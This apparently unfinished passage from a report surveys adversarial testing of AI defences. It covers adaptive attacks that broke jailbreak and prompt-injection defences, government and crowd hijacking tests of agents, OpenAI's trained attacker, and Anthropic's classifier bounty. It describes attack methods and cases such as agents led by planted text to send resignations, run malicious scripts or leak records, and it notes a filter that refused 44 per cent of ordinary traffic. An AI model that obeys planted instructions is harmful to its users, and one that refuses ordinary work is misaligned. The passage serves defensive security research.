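Because Go is a game of perfect information, the adversary could give KataGo's network the same position KataGo would face. A drone's enemy usually can't see its sensor readings or orders, so he has to guess how it will react. But hidden information also lets him use decoys and jamming, which don't exist in Go. A chatbot's user can see the conversation, but not necessarily the provider's hidden instructions or the filters that screen the replies.

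The biggest difference between attacking a Go program and attacking a drone is that the drone's enemy can't have unlimited rematches, because he may lose equipment or lives in each attempt. If he captures a drone and extracts its software, however, he can run the rematches in a simulator, though the tricks he finds may work only in simulation, a problem air combat testers also face. Encrypting the software and making it erase itself after a crash would therefore protect against this kind of training as well as theft.

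A chatbot is much easier to practise on, but its provider can limit the number of attempts, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. KataGo had no such protections. A developer who publishes a model's parameters loses them too, because anyone can then attack a private copy indefinitely, with more access than the Go adversary had, and the developer can't recall the copies. An attack developed this way may also work on closed models, as Pelrine's did on other people's Go programs.

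### How long an update protects

Changing the target helps only if the changes come faster than new attacks. Suppose an attacker gets a copy of each new version on the day of its release and needs C GPU-days to train an attack on it. With g processors he needs C/g days. If the defender issues an update every U days and each update defeats the previous attack, then the share of time in which the attacker has a working attack is

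1 − C/(gU),

or zero if C/g exceeds U. For the last attack on KataGo, C was 293. With monthly updates, an attacker with ten processors would have a working attack about 2 per cent of the time. With 100 processors, he would have one about 90 per cent of the time.

These percentages apply only to Go, since attacking a drone or a chatbot could take far more or far less effort. The formula also understates the attacker's advantage, because a routine update may not defeat the old attack. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries beat every KataGo network of the same design that they tested, including networks released many months apart, until KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to the training data. The developers could do this because the researchers had told them about the attack. An enemy who finds such a weakness in a drone has good reason to keep it secret until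 it is needed in battle.

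## Twelve language-model defences retested by adaptive attackers

The Go researchers trained a new adversary after each repair. Few developers of language-model defences had tested their own work that way by October 2025. That month, Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve well-known defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, ten of the twelve failed in about 90 per cent or more of cases in at least one test.

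### Four ways to attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to beat it. They used a gradient attack, which requires white-box access, on only one of the twelve, because such attacks work poorly on text.

For four defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning. An attacking model with no safety training made an attempt, read the target's reply and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. The researchers ran 32 sessions on each test item and trained the attacker on the results. Several of the scores used the target's numerical probabilities, which require the middle level of access. Against one defence, the attacker made no progress at first and then improved abruptly, much like the main Go adversary.

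For the other defences they used a genetic search, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10. A simple "failed" would not have shown which attempts to build on. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. It needed only the system's outputs, though in tests of filters it also received the filter's confidence score.

The fourth method was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it worked, but nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

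### Results by kind of defence

Some defences only change the model's instructions. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases, but the adaptive search succeeded in at least 95 per cent on three of the four models tested.

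The 1 per cent figure overstates how well Spotlighting works, because it comes from a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. Fixed attacks on that model succeeded only 5 per cent of the time without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks succeeded in 28 per cent of cases with Spotlighting and 30 per cent without it, so the defence did little even against known attacks. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses a program to find wording that blocks jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it in 98 per cent of cases and the gradient attack in 96 per cent.

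Other developers train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign reported that fixed injections succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but the search raised the rate to 96 per cent. Reinforcement learning beat both Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, and StruQ, an injection defence, in every case. As with KataGo, the training made these systems resistant to the attacks in the training data but to few others.

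A filter is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model or the user. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters and found that combining several did not solve the problem.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a checking model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and rejects the text if the model fails. The attacker got past this check and made the target do the wrong task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it.

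The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show what the defences cost as well as what they stopped.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Search attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
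| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, so a tester who used only those attacks would have rated both defences perfect. PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, which are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers.

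The underlying model could matter more than the defence. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, no fixed attack succeeded, even without a defence. The search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases on the undefended model and in 47 to 81 per cent with defences. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these figures, but they didn't test this.

Nasr and colleagues also left out an important group of defences. Systems such as CaMeL plan an agent's steps before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't add new ones. This design would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that such systems suit a limited range of tasks, but their results give no reason to think that adaptive attackers would beat these systems as easily.

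### The contest and the search program

People and the search program attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent of them.

This comparison favours the people because it counts all the contestants as one attacker but gives the program only one run. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two contestants. A developer limited to one attacker would therefore have had little reason to prefer a typical contestant to the program, though a contest has the advantage that hundreds of people try different things.

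The success rates per submission can't be used to rank the defences, because they probably also reflect who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted something that worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning mode on, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4 per cent with it, which suggests that MELON made each attempt much harder. But on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it, and a filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers.

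### What image researchers had already learned

Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually make one by calculating the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, and changing the pixels that way in small steps.

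*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient. Some used a calculation that had no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some passed the image through so many stages that the gradient became extremely small or large. Standard attacks failed, and the developers took this as evidence of robustness.

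The weaknesses remained, and Athalye and colleagues exploited them in three ways. They replaced the calculation that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation, took an average over the randomness, or restated the problem to remove the long chain of stages. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. One of the two defences that hadn't spoiled the gradient kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack. Its developers had trained the classifier on new attacks optimised against it at every stage of training, whereas a fixed collection of attacks soon becomes outdated.

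They also listed signs that a test has failed to find the best attack. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed. If either isn't true, the attack is flawed and the test gives little evidence about the defence.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers tested image defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen recent defences they chose, though almost every one had come with an adaptive test. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because someone has to study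 each defence and work out where it might fail.

### Why the field had to relearn it

Language-model defences are harder to test than image defences, partly because gradient-based attacks work poorly on text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that an attacker on an image classifier has a precise goal, a limit on how much the picture may change, and a gradient to follow. An attacker on a language model has to swap whole words or fragments, and small changes can have unpredictable effects. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and it makes mistakes too. Companies also update closed models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

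Researchers had no reliable attack that needed little computation, so many went back to fixed lists of old jailbreaks. Others ran a standard attack program with limited computation and did not adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

Cost was another deterrent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (February 2025) noted that adaptive attacks had beaten more than 50 published defences in earlier research, but predicted that outsiders were unlikely to do the same for language models because attacks were slow and expensive. A smaller effort was already under way by then, in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injections and bypassed each one more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

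The same researchers wrote much of this criticism. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 studies, the paper by Rando and colleagues, and *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the last three. Their shared opinion of the field shouldn't count as several independent judgements. Their successful attacks are stronger evidence because the results don't depend on opinion.

### How powerful an attacker is realistic?

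Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and an army can change a key overnight but not a whole system. In the test of MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 95 per cent of cases with information about the defence and in 76 per cent even without it.

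The assumption about computing power is more controversial. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone who studies an attacker for security reasons should describe at least one plausible real situation in which that attacker would appear. In network intrusion detection, for example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to evade a detector.

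Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, make the fullest case for counting the attacker's costs. They argue that real attackers have budgets, so a developer who makes attacks too expensive to be worthwhile may have done enough. The attack success rate after ten attempts is the same for a model that fails on the first attempt as for one that fails on the tenth. They therefore plot the success rate against the total computation used by the attacker, the target and the program that judges the replies.

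Nasr and colleagues reply that whether a defence works is a separate question from how much computing it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has, as with good encryption, but a day on rented processors is far less than that.

The paper's results make the dispute less important than it sounds. On AgentDojo, the median number of queries in a successful search ranged from 13 to 110 across the defended models. These figures exclude failed searches and the computing used by the attacker's own models, but they are far lower than the 256,000 queries of a standard gradient attack. The contestants also beat the defences without any special knowledge of them.

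The measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a model of 7 billion parameters, a gradient attack needed about 17 times as much computing as a set of ready-made disguises to reach a 50 per cent success rate. The disguises also worked more often within ten attempts, at 94 per cent against 73 per cent for the gradient attack. A full run of the disguises on 200 harmful requests took at most about an hour on one processor, or 18 seconds per request. The models tested were small and openly available, so frontier models may take far more computing to attack.

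Attackers can also share or reuse what they find. Suppose an attack costs C to discover and c each time someone uses it, and succeeds with probability p for a gain of V. It pays for itself after

N = C / (pV − c)

uses, provided pV is greater than c. If discovery costs $10,000, each use costs 10 cents, and one use in 20 brings in $50, the attacker breaks even after about 4,170 uses. A spammer could reach that number in an afternoon. If somebody else has already published the attack, C is zero and he profits from the start. A high cost of discovery is therefore a good deterrent only if the provider can detect the attack and block it before N uses.

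Some newer tests account for the attacker's budget. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same number of queries, because queries cost money and many suspicious ones may attract attention. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a careful attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on a specified share of requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

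A military tester would probably examine the opponent first, since Directive 3000.09 limits the adversary to "realistic and practicable" countermeasures. Full knowledge of the design would be easy to justify, because enemies capture equipment and recruit spies. A day of rented computing would be too, because any state could afford it. It would be harder to justify access to the filter's confidence score, which few enemies could see, or hundreds of attempts against a target that never changes or raises an alarm. These doubts are a reason to repeat the test without those two advantages and report both results, but not to dismiss the first result, which shows how the defence would fare if the enemy obtained a copy to practise on. The tester might also object that Nasr and colleagues never name the enemy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly demands a stated threat model from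 anyone who proposes a defence, because without one no experiment can properly contradict the claim that the defence works.

### Retests and new defences since October 2025

Other researchers have since confirmed the main finding, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning on 100 examples and tested on a smaller version of MetaSecAlign. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time with one attempt and essentially always with ten. Three search methods averaged between 11 and 21 per cent with one attempt, so a developer who had tested only with those might have thought the defence fairly strong.

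*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. It averaged the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On one small model, the average was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. Both gaps may be too large, because the paper tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from cases known to be vulnerable.

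Their own defence, RETA, trains an agent to check whether its next action serves the user's request, rather than whether the text it has read looks like an attack. A red model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for variety as well as success, which discourages it from repeating a single trick the way Perez and colleagues' red model did. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. This is promising, but several of the twelve defences also had excellent results until outsiders attacked them.

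Another approach is to accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" restricts which risky abilities an agent may combine, such as reading untrusted text and using private data. Progent, a program outside the model, checks each action against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and that an attack written with Progent in mind did no better, at 2.6 per cent. The researchers caution that they tried only one handwritten attack pattern on one weak model. They also warn that developers have tested most defences of this type mainly on fixed attacks, as they did with the defences that later failed.

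*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more evidence for controls outside the model. An adaptive program launched over 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, trying to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that would put the leak rate below about 1 in 5,000, but only for attacks like those the program produced. The task also suits such a check, because software can look for a known secret far more easily than it can tell whether the user wanted to send an email.

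*RAISED* (October 2026) presents a defence and tried the attacker from *PISmith* on it and on other defences. In most of these tests the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* leaves these runs out of its results, whereas a 2018 paper might have presented them as proof of robustness. It claims protection only against fixed attacks and calls resistance to adaptive ones an open question.

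## Hijacking tests of AI agents by government institutes and public competitions

Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences one at a time. Governments and developers also have to test whole agents with access to tools such as a mailbox or a command line. An attacker hijacks an agent by diverting it with a prompt injection. Anyone who can send an email may try this, so opponent coverage depends on where testers get their attacks.

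### Standard attacks and tailored ones

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a hijacking study in January 2025. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

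CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a study that used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues later tested several defences. Its scenarios are set in an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank, and an attack succeeds if the agent completes the task the attacker planted. The agent in the study ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's own attacks.

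The strongest standard attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. The institute's staff then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded in 81 per cent.

Attackers can overfit too, by refining an attack until it works only on the cases they practised on. To avoid this, the team developed its attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up.

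CAISI also covered more of the attacker's possible goals by adding planted tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied. A benchmark whose planted tasks are all harmless can miss a serious risk, even if it includes every known method of attack.

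An average success rate can hide differences in how much harm the attacks would do. Across five of the planted tasks, the attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The average counts the two equally, so a developer could lower it by blocking innocuous emails and leave users in almost as much danger as before. The theft rarely succeeded, but attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which can allow many other attacks.

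### The effect of repeated attempts

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attack independently has a probability p = 0.02 of succeeding, the probability that at least one of k = 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A developer could therefore truthfully report that an agent resists 98 per cent of attacks, even though someone who sent it a hundred malicious emails would probably hijack it.

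When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. The formula predicts a rate of practically 100 per cent, because with p = 0.57 and k = 25 the chance of failing every time is below one in a billion.

The likely reason is that 57 per cent was an average of very different rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the five attacks succeeded in 95, 85, 65, 40 and 0 per cent of single attempts, which averages 57 per cent. After 25 tries, the first four would almost certainly have worked at least once and the last would still have failed, so 80 per cent of the attacks would have succeeded. Whenever targets differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates how many a persistent attacker will beat.

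Real attempts also affect one another. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the message raises p over time, so the formula understates his chances. A provider that notices thirty strange emails from one sender and blocks him cuts p to zero. Resending the same message is barely a new trial if the model's settings allow little randomness.

The attacker may not choose k. If the attack is planted in a web page, k depends on how often agents read the page. Each visit may come from a different user, in which case k is the number of potential victims, and a thief who needs only one of them can succeed even if the attack nearly always fails.

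### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which members of the public attack AI models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools, trying to make them break their stated policies, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could attack directly as the user or plant text in outside material. Automated judges scored the results, and experts from the British and American institutes handled appeals.

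The same company ran a successor competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed it together with staff of both institutes and several developers. Attackers could use only planted text. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and, usually, give the user a final reply with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

| | Spring 2025 contest | Successor |
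|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Agents may have improved despite the similar success rates. The contests used different models and scenarios, and concealment made the later one harder for attackers. Direct attacks also lowered the 2025 figure. They succeeded in only 5.7 per cent of that contest's sessions, which could include several attempts, compared with 27.1 per cent for planted text.

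In the 2025 contest, participants got every model to commit every type of violation the contest asked for. In the successor contest they beat every model at least once, but success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 139 for an even chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This difference is real, but a program could make 139 attempts in minutes.

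The formula again does not account for how uneven the weaknesses were. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or some 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, about seven scenarios would be expected to have no successful attacks, but 24 had none. The model was apparently very strong in most scenarios and weak in a few, although participants may also have given up early on the hard ones.

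For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words of a working attack and score again. Sixty-three of the successes were near-copies of one template, all from one person. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The researchers sorted the attempts by method into 27 strategies.

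They describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to discover or guess these things. But an attacker with the same information and more skill than the participants could exceed these rates.

### Transfer between models and the effect of size

To see how well attacks transferred between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded against the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2025, and had also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

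The template behind the 63 near-copies worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models from several developers, which suggests a weakness in how language models generally learn to follow instructions. A tester with little money gets the most from attacks collected against the toughest available model, because a set collected from easy targets would make a strong model look nearly perfect.

However, many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single success can't show how reliably an attacker could exploit a weakness.

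Larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust. Giving models more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. Developers rarely disclose a model's size, so both studies also compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the successor contest, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, which is weak and could easily arise by chance among so few models.

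Within one model family, the more capable models were sometimes more robust. Attackers succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent against the less capable Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same GPQA score, about 85 per cent, and attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that each developer's training methods matter more than capability.

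### Attackers that developers train

OpenAI tests ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user, with an automated attacker. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections. Before committing to an attack, it sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft and then tries again.

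OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker knows more than a real one would. This is an advantage when the aim is to find weaknesses first. OpenAI says the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

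OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the attacks to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. But it published no success rates for attacks before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the new agent resists unfamiliar attacks or only those it was trained on. The Go program KataGo remained beatable after nine rounds of similar training. The most informative figure would be the success rate of a new attacker trained from scratch against the updated agent.

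OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had also warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable.

Attack success rates reported in 2026 appear much lower. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind results in which attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In the earlier reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

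These are replays of known attacks, though. Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that had beaten their own models, so some of the improvement could be overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a new attacker made up of several teams of AI agents that search for injections in parallel. Each team starts from a different strategy, and the agents can post notes for one another and look up the best attempts so far.

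The researchers tested the attacker in 100 artificial scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and planted text is meant to make the agent record someone's vital signs in a health app. The attacker reliably hijacked even models that had done well on public benchmarks. All the targets became easier to hijack when the researchers gave the attacker a more capable model. Three models whose parameters anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were especially easy to hijack.

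Kurakin and colleagues chose a harmless goal, a stray entry in a health app, because they wanted to know whether a model ignores planted instructions or merely recognises dangerous ones. A model that only recognises dangerous instructions might refuse to send a ransom note but obey a series of innocent-looking orders that together amount to the same crime. The choice is still open to objection, because the same attacker might fail more often with a goal that the model recognises as harmful. The researchers also switched off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, so their results apply to the model and not to the finished product. The successor contest left out such filters too.

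If agents resist fewer attacks as attackers become more capable, a test result becomes outdated even if the agent doesn't change. An agent that withstood the best automated attacker of 2025 may fail against one built on a 2026 model.

### What each source of attacks finds and misses

| Source | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Old weaknesses that return after an update | Attacks written since, or written for this system |
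| Small expert team | Weaknesses peculiar to one system; new goals for attackers | Whatever a few people with similar training don't think of |
| Crowd | Unusual ideas; weaknesses that many models share | Hard or unrewarding scenarios that participants abandon |
| Trained attacker | Long, laborious attacks; weaknesses in each new version | Methods unlike those that earned it rewards |

Fixed test sets are still useful, despite their poor record against adaptive attackers, because every system faces the same questions. Reflection, which developed the open model Beam, tested full-precision and compressed versions of it on the same human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests at full precision, and 89.7 and 88.5 per cent in its two compressed forms, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These requests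 came from users rather than planted text, but fixed sets have the same advantage in hijacking tests. A crowd of attackers could hardly have shown that compression made so little difference, because they would have attacked each version differently.

Kurakin and colleagues observe that attackers trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, tend to produce attacks with little variety, as Perez and colleagues' red model did in 2022. Giving each team of agents its own strategy is one way to increase variety. But if every agent runs on the same model, even a large number of teams may miss the same attacks.

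Public competitions bring in a wider range of attackers, but Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had an outsized influence on their results. An organiser may therefore gain more by attracting two more experts than by doubling the number of entrants. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI argues that contests are particularly useful once models can resist known fixed attacks, and it plans to use the contest's data to improve its own tests.

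Using two sources also gives testers a rough way to estimate what both have missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. Suppose the experts find a kinds of weakness and the trained attacker finds b, with m in common. If the two searched independently, the experts' share of the attacker's finds, m/b, should be about the same as their share of all the weaknesses that exist. The total is then roughly

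N = ab/m.

With a = 20, b = 30 and m = 12, N is 50. The two sources together found 38, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both sources tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Crowds and military secrecy

Few military tests resemble a contest among hundreds of strangers, though the Pentagon has tried crowdsourced red-teaming on language models. The AlphaDogfight Trials came closest among tests of military autonomy, because separate teams built opponents for one another. DARPA could open them to small companies and a university institute because the fights were in a simplified simulator, well before the programme used real aircraft and produced classified results.

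Only people with security clearances can take part in a classified test. They often come from the same services and companies and have learned the same tactics, so even a large group may think alike. Rules that limit each person to the information they need can also stop attackers from building on one another's discoveries.

The repeated-attempts formula also applies to leaks. If each participant has a one in a thousand chance of revealing what he learns, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 per cent for a team of ten and 37 per cent for 464 participants, the number in Gray Swan's second contest. A leak can also do more lasting damage to a weapon than to a chatbot, because an armed force may have to replace a sensor on every missile it owns, while OpenAI could send a retrained agent to all its users.

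Organizers of AI contests also withhold some of their findings. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model, and gave the full set to the British and American institutes. They could let strangers attack the models because most were already available to the public. Letting a crowd attack a new drone's guidance software, which is not public, would reveal how it behaves.

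One compromise would be to let the public attack an unclassified stand-in and have a cleared team try the best ideas on the real system. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the job of leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Department of Defense on methods, so CAISSI might help run the public half. The results on transfer suggest that the stand-in should be hard to beat, because attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. But people used the Go trap against other programs far more successfully than the adversary itself did, so the cleared team would probably have to adapt the public's ideas to the weapon rather than replay them unchanged.

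## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers through successive red teams

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters meant to stop its model, Claude, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Paid outsiders, members of the public and a government institute have attacked them, and Anthropic has rebuilt them several times. Most developers of language-model defences skipped this repeated attack and repair.

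### A written list and two filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and forbid. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and replies for each category on the list. Programs then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated red team adds attacks based on descriptions of known methods. The researchers train the filters on all these examples and a pool of harmless conversations.

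The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after each token of Claude's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more answers to innocent users. When a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the list and train new classifiers without collecting examples by hand.

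### The bounty on the prototype

Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, and invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a prototype over two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question. For most of the programme, they could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

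About 183 people actively took part in the red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it in total, with a 90 per cent range of 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. By that standard, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

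One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of the filters, for example with long answers that gained points through length alone. The bounty therefore exposed faults in the surrounding software and the scoring that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

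The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A filter that refused everything would withstand attacks in any bounty, so the prototype's record is weak evidence of how well a version acceptable to customers would perform.

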